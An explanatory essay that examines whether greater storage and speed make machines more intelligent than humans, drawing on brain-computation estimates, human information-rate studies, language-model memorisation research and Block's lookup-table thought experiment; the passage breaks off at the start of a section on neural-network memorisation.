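# Storage, speed and intelligence: how to compare the cognitive capability of humans and machines

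## What does it mean to say that a machine is more intelligent than a person?

Comparisons of human and machine intelligence often begin with hardware. A computer can store an exact copy of a large library, and its switches change state far faster than a nerve cell can fire. Many people conclude from this that machines already exceed human intelligence, or will one day far exceed it. Judging whether that follows requires computer science, psychology and a good deal of philosophy, because researchers have never agreed on what intelligence is.

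The comparison is about as old as the field. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) noted that the machine parts most like nerve cells ran about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He treated this as a margin of safety and drew no conclusion about intelligence from it. He wrote that the problem was "mainly one of programming".

Others have drawn broader conclusions from such figures. In 2017 Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, said that the number of "brain cells" in chips would pass the number of neurons in a human brain the following year. Fortune's *SoftBank Predicts Big Things for ARM's Internet of Things Business* (2017) reported that he also described a thirty-year vision of a computer brain with an IQ of 10,000. SpaceDaily's *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish* (2025) reported that Son told South Korea's president that the human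 brain and the goldfish brain differ by a factor of 10,000, and that AI will be "10,000 times smarter than us". Son did not explain how a comparison of brains supports a comparison of intelligence.

### The inference, premise by premise

Written out in full, the reasoning looks like this:

1. A machine has N times the storage or speed of a human brain.
2. Storage and speed are what intelligence consists of, or they are what limits it.
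3. So the machine is, or will be, vastly more intelligent than a human.

Premise 1 is a matter of measurement, and people can argue over the value of N. But even if the most generous estimate is correct, nothing about intelligence follows without premise 2. A warehouse has thousands of times the storage of a kitchen cupboard, but the extra storage doesn't produce better meals. Premise 2 joins two quite different ideas with an "or".

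If intelligence consists of computing speed, the inference that a faster machine is more intelligent is valid, but it only repeats the definition. In 1997 someone asked on a mailing list whether a human brain would become a superintelligence if it ran fast enough. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (1997), in *Re: Genius dogs*, answered yes if one defines intelligence "in terms of exaflops" (an exaflop is a billion billion arithmetic steps per second), but no under the definition of smartness that Yudkowsky preferred. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, instead assumed that speed and intelligence are conceptually independent, so that a speed-up with no other relevant change does not count as a gain in intelligence. Both positions are stipulations, and we can't learn from either whether a faster mind could run a company or find a proof.

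The more serious reading is "what limits it", in which the right procedures exist, or will exist, and storage and speed determine how far they can go. Son came close to this view in 2025, when he wrote in SoftBank's *It all began with a photo* that processing power and speed "may translate into raw intelligence".

Differences between people give this reading some appeal. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, discussed the psychologist Arthur Jensen's hypothesis that all normal humans have the same intellectual mechanisms and differ only in quantitative, physiological ways (*What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, 2007). McCarthy took these differences to be in speed, short-term memory and the ability to form accurate long-term memories. If Jensen is right, something like premise 2 is true when we compare one person with another. But McCarthy thought that machines had plenty of speed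 and memory and lacked the mechanisms. He thought even the computers of thirty years earlier would have been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them".

That judgment was about the software of 2007. AI has changed enormously since, but the logical point still holds. A quantity that explains the differences among systems with the same design can explain very little about the differences between systems with different designs.

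Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* contains perhaps the best-known forecast based on hardware, but the forecast depends on more than premise 2. In the reconstruction in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil estimates that all living human brains together perform roughly 10²⁶ computations per second. He projects that by the mid-2040s, the computers produced in a single year will have a billion times that capacity. This part of the argument goes from premise 1 to the conclusion. But elsewhere in the book, Kurzweil calls hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient" and argues separately that research on the brain will supply the software.

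This gives a better version of the inference, with the extra premise that adequate algorithms will arrive along with the hardware. AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil never puts software progress on the same timetable as hardware progress, so a reader cannot tell whether the software would come in time. Someone who accepts the extra premise has a real argument for vast superiority, but it no longer rests on storage and speed alone. Even then, "limits" leaves open how much extra speed adds to capability, since doubling a machine's speed might double what it can do or barely change it.

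### Resources, algorithms and capability

The inference conflates three different things. *Computational resources* are the storage, operations per second, bandwidth and number of copies available to a system, however it uses them. An *algorithm* is the procedure a system uses to turn resources and information into answers or actions. *Capability* is what the system can do on a stated task within stated limits of time, data and cost.

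Suppose a detective finds a telephone number on a scrap of paper at a burglary and wants to know whose it is. The town's phone book lists 100,000 subscribers, far more than the detective could memorise, but they are in order of name, so the detective has to read down the columns to find the number. At one entry per second, reading the whole book takes about 28 hours.

Now suppose the printer sorts the same entries by number. The detective opens the book in the middle, checks whether the number comes earlier or later, ignores the wrong half and repeats. This finds any one of 100,000 entries in at most seventeen steps. The job now takes a minute or two instead of more than a day, even though the book holds the same information and the detective reads no faster.

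Computer scientists call this kind of improvement a gain in *algorithmic efficiency*, meaning that a procedure needs less computation to reach a given level of performance. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that better algorithms have the same net effect as more hardware. More computing power can also make up for a worse algorithm. A computer could read the badly sorted book from end to end in a fraction of a second, so the detective would not need the clever method.

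Neither the phone book nor the computer can identify who broke in, and neither can a pocket calculator, though it multiplies eight-digit numbers faster than the detective can pick up a pencil. The phone book has the storage and the calculator has the speed, but the detective noticed that the scrap of paper mattered, decided to trace the number, and will have to work out what the name implies. The book and the calculator lack a procedure for doing that, and more pages or a faster chip would not supply one. Storage and speed can still matter a great deal once there is an algorithm that can use them, so a detective who knew the phone book by heart and could calculate at the speed of a chip would be formidable.

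### Why a capability needs stated limits

The mailing-list question about the sped-up brain came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997), in *Genius dogs*, who added a thought experiment. Any person of normal intelligence, given enough scrap paper, time and patience, could carry out the steps of any computer program by hand. (A computer has *universality* if it can run any program, given enough time and memory.)

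Bostrom suggested that even dogs could run a program for general intelligence. In his thought experiment, researchers train twenty poodles to perform a computer's elementary operations, with coloured lights as the input and a push of the paw as the output. They then upload the poodles' brains to a gigantic computer and take the majority answer at each step, so that one bored poodle cannot spoil the result. If the uploaded poodles executed the program, the system would produce works of genius.

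Yudkowsky replied that the program would be the intelligent thing here, whoever or whatever carried out its steps. But the poodle example also shows why comparisons of capability need a limit on time and paper. Without one, a dog, a person and a supercomputer following the same program can all compute the same things, so if capability means what they could do eventually, they are equally capable.

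A claim about capability has to specify how long the system gets, because a forecast of tomorrow's weather is useless if it takes a week to compute. It also has to specify how much data the system may use. A student who learns to recognise a disease from ten scans has an ability that a program needing ten million scans lacks, even if the two end up equally accurate. The student has greater *sample efficiency*, which means needing fewer examples to learn something. The claim has to specify cost too, because if one machine solves a problem for a dollar and another for a million dollars, most people can use only the first.

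The human side of the comparison needs limits as well. Genewein and colleagues observe that people become more capable as their technology improves, so the standard for "better than humans" keeps rising. In the extreme case, humans could match a superhuman AI at any task by building one themselves and asking it for the answer. To rule this out, the report uses as its benchmark a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and culture of 2010. A superintelligence would have to outperform such groups reliably, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The exact numbers are somewhat arbitrary, but they make the claim specific enough to test.

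### AGI and superintelligence

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means a system about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues use the term in nearly this sense, with the median human as the standard. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) require more. The system must match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", which they test with the kinds of tests psychologists use on people.

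The choice of comparison group matters because a system could meet the first standard but not the second. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the well-educated-adult definition for naming its comparison group precisely, but criticises it for not stating whether performance in response to prompts is enough. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) raises a more radical objection. It denies that human cognition is general in any meaningful way and favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. Some formal measures don't refer to humans at all.

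*Superintelligence* means a system far more capable than humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. The idea goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", a line that the novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, helped to make famous. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, asked for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and listed scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among them. That definition excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but in many fields they do much worse than one person. (Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.)

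In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described three forms that such a system might take:

- A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but much faster. In a passage that *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces, Bostrom calculates that a copy of a human mind running a million times faster would get through a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.
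- A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects working together. It does best on tasks that its members can divide up and work on in parallel, and it improves when someone adds members or organises them better.
- A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better in the quality of its thinking. Bostrom explains this by analogy with the gap between humans and other animals. It could do intellectual work that humans, in practice, just can't.

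The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* compares these to three ways of being a better baker: baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes. Vinge made a similar distinction two decades earlier, calling a mind that is merely fast "weak superhumanity" and reserving "strong superhumanity" for something more than greater speed.

Resources affect the three forms differently. Faster hardware yields a speed superintelligence only if there is already a program that does what a human mind does, so running a calculator a million times faster would not produce one. With such a program, more machines could run more copies, which might form a collective superintelligence. No value of N in premise 1 amounts to a quality superintelligence. But Bostrom thinks each form could eventually create the others, so a fast enough mind might develop a quality superintelligence through research.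 This is one of the main arguments that speed would be enough in the end.

### Ahead on some tasks, ahead overall, vastly ahead

People who say machines are more intelligent than humans may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

People who say that machines are more intelligent than people may mean that machines do better on some tasks. This has been true since the first calculating machines, and it is compatible with almost any view about general intelligence. Genewein and colleagues do not count the program AlphaGo as a superintelligence, because it is superhuman in only one domain, the board game Go.

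People may also mean that a machine is more intelligent overall. This is easy to judge if the machine is ahead on every task. If it is ahead on some and behind on others, even a long list of wins may not settle the question, because the answer depends on which tasks are included and how much each one counts. For example, a bigger lead in arithmetic doesn't make up for failing to plan a week's work unless someone has decided how much weight to give arithmetic relative to planning.

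The claim that machines are *vastly* more intelligent also requires a scale that measures how much more intelligent one thing is than another. Son's figure, an IQ of 10,000, shows the difficulty. According to McCarthy, IQ was originally the age at which children normally reach a certain score divided by the age of the child who reached it (and, by convention, multiplied by 100). Taken literally, an IQ of 10,000 would describe a ten-year-old who does as well as the typical thousand-year-old. More generally, *Superintelligence 5* points out that it is not obvious how to multiply the quality of a mind by a particular factor.

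Chalmers describes superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This avoids multiplication and is easier to picture, but it still compares the sizes of two gaps, and Chalmers assumes for the sake of argument that some measure assigns a value of intelligence to every system. A person who rejects that assumption can still ask which tasks a machine could do, in a given time and at a given cost, that no person or group of people could. If there were enough of these tasks and they were important enough, "vastly more intelligent" would be a fair description even without a number.

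## How do brains and computers compare in storage and speed?

Premise 1 of the inference is that a machine has N times the storage or speed of a human brain. Researchers have published many of the figures needed to work out N, but the figures for the brain's storage alone differ by a factor of several hundred million, mostly because researchers have counted different things.

The best-known figure is a speed comparison from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, reproduced in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Bostrom gives neurons a peak rate of about 200 firings per second (200 Hz) and a modern microprocessor about two billion cycles per second (2 GHz), which is ten million times faster. Signals inside a machine can also travel at the speed of light, while nerve fibres carry them at 120 metres per second at most.

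The gap in clock rate matters most for work that has to happen in order. Bostrom estimates that anything a brain does in under a second can involve about a hundred successive steps at most, and perhaps only a few dozen. But a brain has roughly a hundred billion neurons working at the same time, so clock rate, which measures how quickly one step can follow another, is a poor guide to the total work done.

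### Operations per second

People usually compare total work by counting *floating-point operations per second*, or FLOP/s. A floating-point operation is a calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that the brain can.

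Estimating how much computing power is enough to match the brain is a more modest goal than finding an amount equivalent to the brain. Carlsmith's shorter *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020) compares the problem to planning a brick bridge by studying the only bridge in the area. If the old bridge is brick, counting its bricks gives a number that is enough, though a better design might need far fewer. If it is steel, no particular number of bricks is equivalent to it. The brain may well be like the steel bridge, since nobody has shown that neurons do anything like floating-point arithmetic.

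Carlsmith tried four methods and put the most weight on the first, which counts signals between cells. A neuron sends out an electrical pulse, or *spike*, which travels along a fibre to junctions called *synapses* and there affects other neurons. A model that gets each neuron's outgoing signals right can ignore most of the chemistry inside it. The calculation then goes like this:

1. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
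2. An average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, far below its 200 Hz peak. So between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses each second.
3. A computer needs perhaps 1 to 100 operations to work out the effect of each arrival, which comes to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Working out when each neuron fires takes a similar amount of computation, at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of 10¹¹ neurons. Carlsmith guesses that learning fits within the same range, and that the brain's other signals, many of them slower or less precise, add little. These guesses could be too low or too high. One very detailed neural-network model of a single neuron would imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s for a whole brain. But if neurons are noisy and redundant, modelling every one of them is unnecessary.

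The second method takes a part of the brain that computers can already imitate and scales up. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated 10⁹ calculations per second for the retina, assuming it detects edges and motion. Scaling this up gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain, depending on whether one scales by mass, neurons, energy use or something else. But the retina does more than detect edges, and scaling up from neural networks that predict its output more closely gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith also scaled up from an image classifier running at ten images per second, a rate at which people can recognise pictures. This gave 10¹³ to 3×10¹⁷, but it relied on guesses, which Carlsmith calls "very made-up", about what share of the brain does comparable work and how much better people are at it.

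A third method starts from the brain's power consumption of about 20 watts. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, so an ideal computer running on 20 watts could perform at most about 7×10²¹ standard FLOP/s. Matching the brain could in principle take more than this, because the brain may not work by operations that erase bits in the way standard FLOPs do. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were nevertheless confident that it would take far less.

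The last method uses communication. AI Impacts estimated how many signals cross the brain's connections each second, then converted this to 10¹⁶ to 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s using the ratio of arithmetic to similar communication in supercomputers. Carlsmith had not vetted this estimate.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is necessary at under 10%. The 10¹⁵ figure is a careful best guess rather than a measurement. It is in the middle of estimates that run from 10¹² to 10²¹, and all the methods are limited by how little is known about how the brain processes information.

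The numbers for machines are much firmer. Carlsmith gives up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020, and 4×10¹⁷ FLOP/s for Fugaku, a supercomputer that cost about a billion dollars. Nvidia's H100 chip, from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI, and newer chips are faster. If Carlsmith's central guess is right, one H100 does enough arithmetic to match a brain, but if matching a brain takes 10²¹ FLOP/s, it would require a million of them.

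Total speed depends on much more than clock rate. An ordinary processor core that runs at 2 GHz and performs one operation per cycle performs 2×10⁹ operations a second. This is 500,000 times less than the 10¹⁵ estimated for the brain, even though the core's parts switch ten million times faster than neurons. The H100 has a similar clock rate but is much faster than such a core because it performs about half a million operations per cycle.

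A machine with plenty of FLOP/s can still be unable to do a job if it lacks memory or can't get data to its processors in time. Carlsmith describes a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all its synapses. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so the program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

### Response time and throughput

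Speed can also mean *response time*, which is how long you wait for one result, or *throughput*, which is the total output per second. A lorry full of hard disks has very high throughput, but its response time is far too long for a phone call.

Language models show the difference. They write text one *token* (a word or a piece of one) at a time, computing each token using *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. It uses only about 104 billion of them for each token, according to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. By the usual rule of thumb of two operations per parameter used, each token takes about 2×10¹¹ operations, so a chip performing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could in principle do the arithmetic for 5,000 tokens a second.

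No user sees text arrive at that rate. The model has to finish each token before it can start the next, and for each token the chips must fetch the parameters from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. Companies therefore serve many users at once, so that the chips do more arithmetic with each set of parameters they fetch. One user might get about 100 tokens a second while the service as a whole produces far more. Buying more chips lets a company serve more users, but does much less to shorten each user's wait.

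Either a model or a person can be faster, depending on the task. A model can write a page before a person has finished the first sentence. But a model that works through a problem in writing before answering may take minutes, and a person recognises an object in about half a second.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), two neuroscientists at Caltech, estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human throughput is about 10 bits per second. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Zheng and Meister count only differences in behaviour that matter to the task, which excludes, for example, how hard a typist hits a key.

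An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Typists slow down drastically when given random letters. In The Transmitter's interview *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*, Meister says the rate is about the same when people only have to take information in, which suggests that the fingers are not the bottleneck. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded inspected the cube for 5.5 seconds. Specifying one of the cube's possible arrangements takes 65 bits, so the rate was about 12 bits per second. The record holder for memorising a shuffled pack of cards took in about 18 bits per second.

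The full list ranges from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, so "ten" is a rough summary.

Zheng and Meister compare this with the input from the senses. A cone, one of the eye's colour-detecting cells, can transmit about 270 bits per second, and an eye has six million cones, which makes 1.6 billion bits per second. Rounded to 10⁹, this is about a hundred million times more than people use. The ratio depends on where the input is measured. Zheng and Meister themselves put the capacity of the optic nerve at 10⁸ bits per second or less, because the retina has already compressed the picture. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports a lower figure of about 10⁷, based on recordings of guinea-pig retinas scaled up to human size.

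The output figure has drawn more objections. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes a reply by the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who argue that the limit leaves out the unconscious control of movement, which they think accounts for most of the information a human processes. Standing up or recovering from a trip takes many signals that aren't counted. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but called the argument for the limit "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that all the existing estimates come from people acting through a natural body and a fixed task, so they don't establish what a brain could do through some other channel.

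Zheng and Meister anticipated a related worry, that the brain absorbs far more than people can report. They discuss kittens raised among vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. The stripes limited the angles the kittens saw to a range of about 40 degrees instead of 180. Learning this perfectly takes about two bits, since log₂(180/40) is roughly 2. This answers the worry in that one case, but other kinds of unconscious learning could still involve far more information.

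Even if the figure of 10 bits per second is right, it measures a person's output, and a small output can require a lot of computation. A chess program might examine millions of positions to choose one of about thirty legal moves, and that choice amounts to only about five bits. So 10 bits per second of output is consistent with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s of computation.

Machines are moderately faster on this measure. A hundred tokens is around 75 words, so at one bit per character, a model writing a hundred tokens per second produces nearly 400 bits per second, about forty times the typist's rate. This gap is much smaller than the ten-million-fold difference in clock rates.

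### What a brain stores

Neuroscientists generally think that memories are stored mainly in the strengths of synapses. Multiplying the number of synapses by the number of bits each can hold therefore gives an estimate of the brain's storage. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) found a way to estimate the number of bits per synapse.

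Researchers studied electron-microscope reconstructions of tissue from the hippocampus, a region important for forming memories, in three rats. A synapse's strength correlates with its size, particularly the volume of the *spine head*, a small bump on the receiving neuron. Occasionally one nerve fibre makes two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses have had the same history of signals, so if experience sets their size, they should be the same size. Any difference between them is a measure of how imprecise the process is.

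In the 17 pairs that Bartol and colleagues analysed, the sizes were nearly identical. The typical variation within a pair was about 8% of the average, compared with 39% for synapses that shared a fibre but were on different branches. Across the whole sample, the largest spine heads were 60 times the size of the smallest. They calculated that about 26 sizes would fit into that range if an ideal observer had to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time. Since 2^4.7 is about 26, each synapse can store about 4.7 bits.

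The sample is small and comes from one region of the rat brain, though a stricter threshold of 76% barely changes the result (23 sizes and 4.5 bits). A more important limitation is that the brain could use such precision only slowly. It can't read out the 4.7 bits from a single spike, because synapses are unreliable and many spikes arrive without triggering any release of the chemical that passes the signal on. Averaging out this source of noise alone could take from a few seconds to more than twenty minutes, depending on how reliable the synapse is and how often the neuron fires.

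With 10¹⁴ synapses, the total comes to 4.7×10¹⁴ bits, or about 60 terabytes. It would be ten times as much with 10¹⁵ synapses.

In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer (unconnected with Landauer's principle in physics) instead measured what people remember. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes his method. Landauer drew on experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. Minutes or days later, experimenters tested them, often with multiple-choice questions, so that even a vague memory would help. Comparing their scores with those of people who had never encountered the material removed the effect of good guessing. Landauer converted the remaining difference into bits and divided by the time spent studying. The result was close to two bits per second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime, that adds up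 to somewhat more than 10⁹ bits, or a few hundred megabytes.

Landauer also tried other methods, which Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) summarise in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*. One used dictionaries to estimate how many words Stanford students knew, and counted each word as 30 to 50 bits. All the methods gave about the same order of magnitude. Mollica and Piantadosi themselves estimate that everything an adult knows about English takes 12.5 million bits, nearly all of it for the meanings of words. That would be about 1% of Landauer's total, which seems plausible.

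Merkle points out that nobody measured the bits involved in learning to ride a bicycle, so the figure leaves them out. It is also an estimate of what people do retain, and they might have room for much more. Landauer made this explicit in a reply to a critic, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (Landauer, 1988).

Zheng and Meister set a more generous limit. A person who took in information at about the rate of the memory champions, day and night, for a hundred years, and forgot nothing would store about 3×10¹⁰ bits, or less than four gigabytes. They conclude that synapses could hold about ten thousand times more than they ever need to. This conclusion is only as reliable as the low estimate of how fast people take in information.

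*On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) estimates that a record of the brain's wiring would take between 0.14 and 95 petabytes of storage (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes). The range is so wide partly because published counts run from 30 to 138 billion neurons and from 1,000 to 30,000 synapses per neuron. The totals are large because recording which two neurons a synapse joins, and where on each, takes up to 14 bytes (112 bits), while recording its strength takes fewer than five bits.

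### What a language model stores

K3's parameters take up about 5.56 terabytes at 16 bits each. But a parameter may hold less than 16 bits of useful information, just as a notebook may have blank pages.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much information a language model's parameters can store. They trained small models on sequences of 64 tokens, drawing each token at random from 2,048 possibilities, so each token carried exactly 11 bits and each sequence carried 704. The data had no patterns, so a model could get better at predicting them only by memorising them. To find how much a model had memorised, they calculated how many bits it would take to write down the data with the trained model's help and subtracted this from the original total. As the datasets grew, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits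 per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

The models in this experiment had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, so applying the figure to a trillion parameters means extrapolating by a factor of at least 50,000. Morris and colleagues trained larger models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, but used them to test a separate prediction about whether one can tell which texts a model was trained on. The figure may also be less accurate for models like K3, which use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. The experiment measured rote storage, whereas a model trained on ordinary text begins to generalise once it reaches its storage capacity. An earlier study by Allen-Zhu and Li found about 2 bits per parameter.

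### A trillion parameters against a brain

If 3.6 bits per parameter still holds for a model with a trillion parameters, the model can memorise 3.6×10¹² bits, or 450 gigabytes. Here is how various figures for the brain compare.

| What one counts in the brain | Bits | Compared with the model |
|---|---|---|
| What people retain over a lifetime (Landauer) | 10⁹ | 3,600 times less |
| The most a person could take in over 100 years (Zheng and Meister) | 3×10¹⁰ | 120 times less |
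| Strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses (Bartol and colleagues) | 4.7×10¹⁴ | 130 times more |
| A full description of the wiring (Nowinski) | 10¹⁵ to 8×10¹⁷ | 300 to 200,000 times more |

One can therefore cite Landauer to argue that machines already store thousands of times more than people, or Bartol and colleagues to argue that the brain is still far ahead, and the arithmetic would be right either way. Using a model the size of K3 would roughly triple the machine's figure but wouldn't change the ranking.

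A synapse and a parameter are not equivalent units, and the table's bit figures for them measure different things. The 4.7 bits come from counting how many sizes of synapse can be told apart. The matching figure for a parameter is the 16 bits it occupies in the file, which determine how many distinct values it can take. On that basis, the brain has 4.7×10¹⁴ bits, about 30 times the model's 1.6×10¹³. The 3.6 bits come from testing how much information a trained model has kept. The matching figure for the brain is Landauer's 10⁹ bits divided among 10¹⁴ synapses, or a hundred-thousandth of a bit each. This comparison is still not quite fair, because Morris and colleagues filled their models to the limit and nobody has filled a person's memory that way.

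Parameters and synapses also work differently. A parameter is a number in a file that a chip can read exactly and repeatedly, and it normally stays fixed once training ends. A synapse is a noisy, living connection between neurons that stores a strength, takes part in the computation and keeps changing with experience. Which neurons it connects also matters, because the brain can store information by growing a connection between two neurons that had none. In a language model, the designers fix the connections in advance, and training changes only the numbers.

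A model that can search a disk has the disk's storage as well as its parameters. Nowinski estimates that Frontier, then the world's most powerful supercomputer, could store the wiring of 86 billion neurons with between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses each. With enough disks, the machine comes out ahead in every row of the table. But if external storage counts for machines, the figure for people should also include the libraries they can use.

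## Can a system remember far more and still be less intelligent?

A computer with enough disks can store more than a brain, however we measure the brain's capacity. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine with unlimited storage and almost nothing else.

Block's target was the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time, such as an hour. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Since judges can be gullible, Block considered a stricter standard, under which a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything that anyone might type. "Intelligent" here means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

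The machine works like this:

1. Programmers list every conversation that a typist could fit into an hour. The list is enormous but finite, because there are only so many strings of letters that anyone can type in that time.
2. They keep the conversations in which one side's contributions all make sense. To give the machine a consistent personality, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
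3. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
4. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It carries on in this way until the hour is up.

This machine meets the stricter standard because it has a sensible reply to everything. Block nevertheless thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, he credits the programmer who thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is copying each grandmaster's moves in the game against the other.

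Two systems could give the same replies to every possible question, one by reasoning and the other by looking them up, so behaviour alone doesn't reveal the procedure that produces it. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. He doesn't require machines to think as people do. He would call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours, and he rules out only processing as elementary as the lookup machine's.

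If Block is right, intelligence can't consist of storage, because his machine has more storage than any real computer but no intelligence. A reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Even if this is correct, it doesn't support the idea that intelligence consists of storage.

### The size of the table

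Block considers the objection that no such machine could exist. The psychologist George Miller estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense (an arbitrary figure) and an hour's conversation contains a hundred such sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations.

Block also describes a smaller version, a branching tree that stores just one reply to each thing the judge could say at each point. The judge types only half of the sentences, so the tree needs about 10⁷⁵⁰ replies for an hour-long conversation.

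Even if the conversation is shortened, the tree quickly becomes too large to store. Answering a single message takes 10¹⁵ replies. At roughly 100 bytes each, they would fill 100,000 terabytes, which a large company could store. Answering two messages takes 10³⁰ replies, and answering six takes 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰).

In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014) calculated how long a machine could keep up a conversation using only memorized replies. People speak about 200 words a minute, and each word carries around five bits of information, or about 17 bits a second. Every extra second therefore multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. Shieber imagined a memory as large as the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume (a cube about 10⁻³⁵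 metres across). It could store enough replies for 37 seconds of conversation. Making the universe ten times wider would add only 0.6 seconds.

Even this limit is too high, because the machine also has to fetch its replies, and signals can't travel faster than light. Allowing for that reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. A ball of memory a mile in radius, with a more realistic density of a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, would last less than six seconds.

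Block replies that he only needs the machine to be logically possible. If someone defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, then an imaginary machine with that capacity and no intelligence refutes the definition, as an imaginary case can refute any other definition. This seems right. But Shieber's calculation matters for understanding what a real machine is doing. If it can keep up a conversation for several minutes on any subject, it can't be looking up whole conversations. It has to store far less than it can say, and work out the rest.

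An observer who knows a program's size as well as its behaviour can infer something about its procedure. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* gives the example of a program tested on a hundred inputs, each a billion bits long, with outputs of the same length. A plain table of those inputs and outputs would take up at least 200 billion bits, so a much smaller program can't be a plain table. Here a small memory counts in the machine's favour, contrary to the idea that more storage implies more intelligence.

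Block also defended his argument by pointing out that real people get bored, misread questions and ramble, so a machine that only had to do as well as most people might manage with a few trees and "a bag of tricks". He was thinking of Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist, which might respond to the word "father" by asking what else came to mind when the user thought of their father. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) maintains that the argument has to use an exhaustive table and can't rely on vaguely imagined tricks. This is a fair demand, because a machine that relies mostly on tricks has a procedure, and whether it is intelligent depends on what the tricks are.

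Some AI researchers would build the size limit into the definition of intelligence. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, held that the task of intelligence is to avoid an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work. On that view, Block's machine is not intelligent because it relies on such an explosion. Block replies that this definition supports his conclusion, since it makes intelligence depend on what happens inside the system.

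### When a network runs out of room

Neural networks both memorise particular items and learn general rules, so researchers can use them to study how the two are related. Morris and colleagues measured storage with random data, which a model can only memorise. Memorisation is harder to identify with ordinary text, because a model that correctly answers "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" may have either memorised the answer or calculated it.

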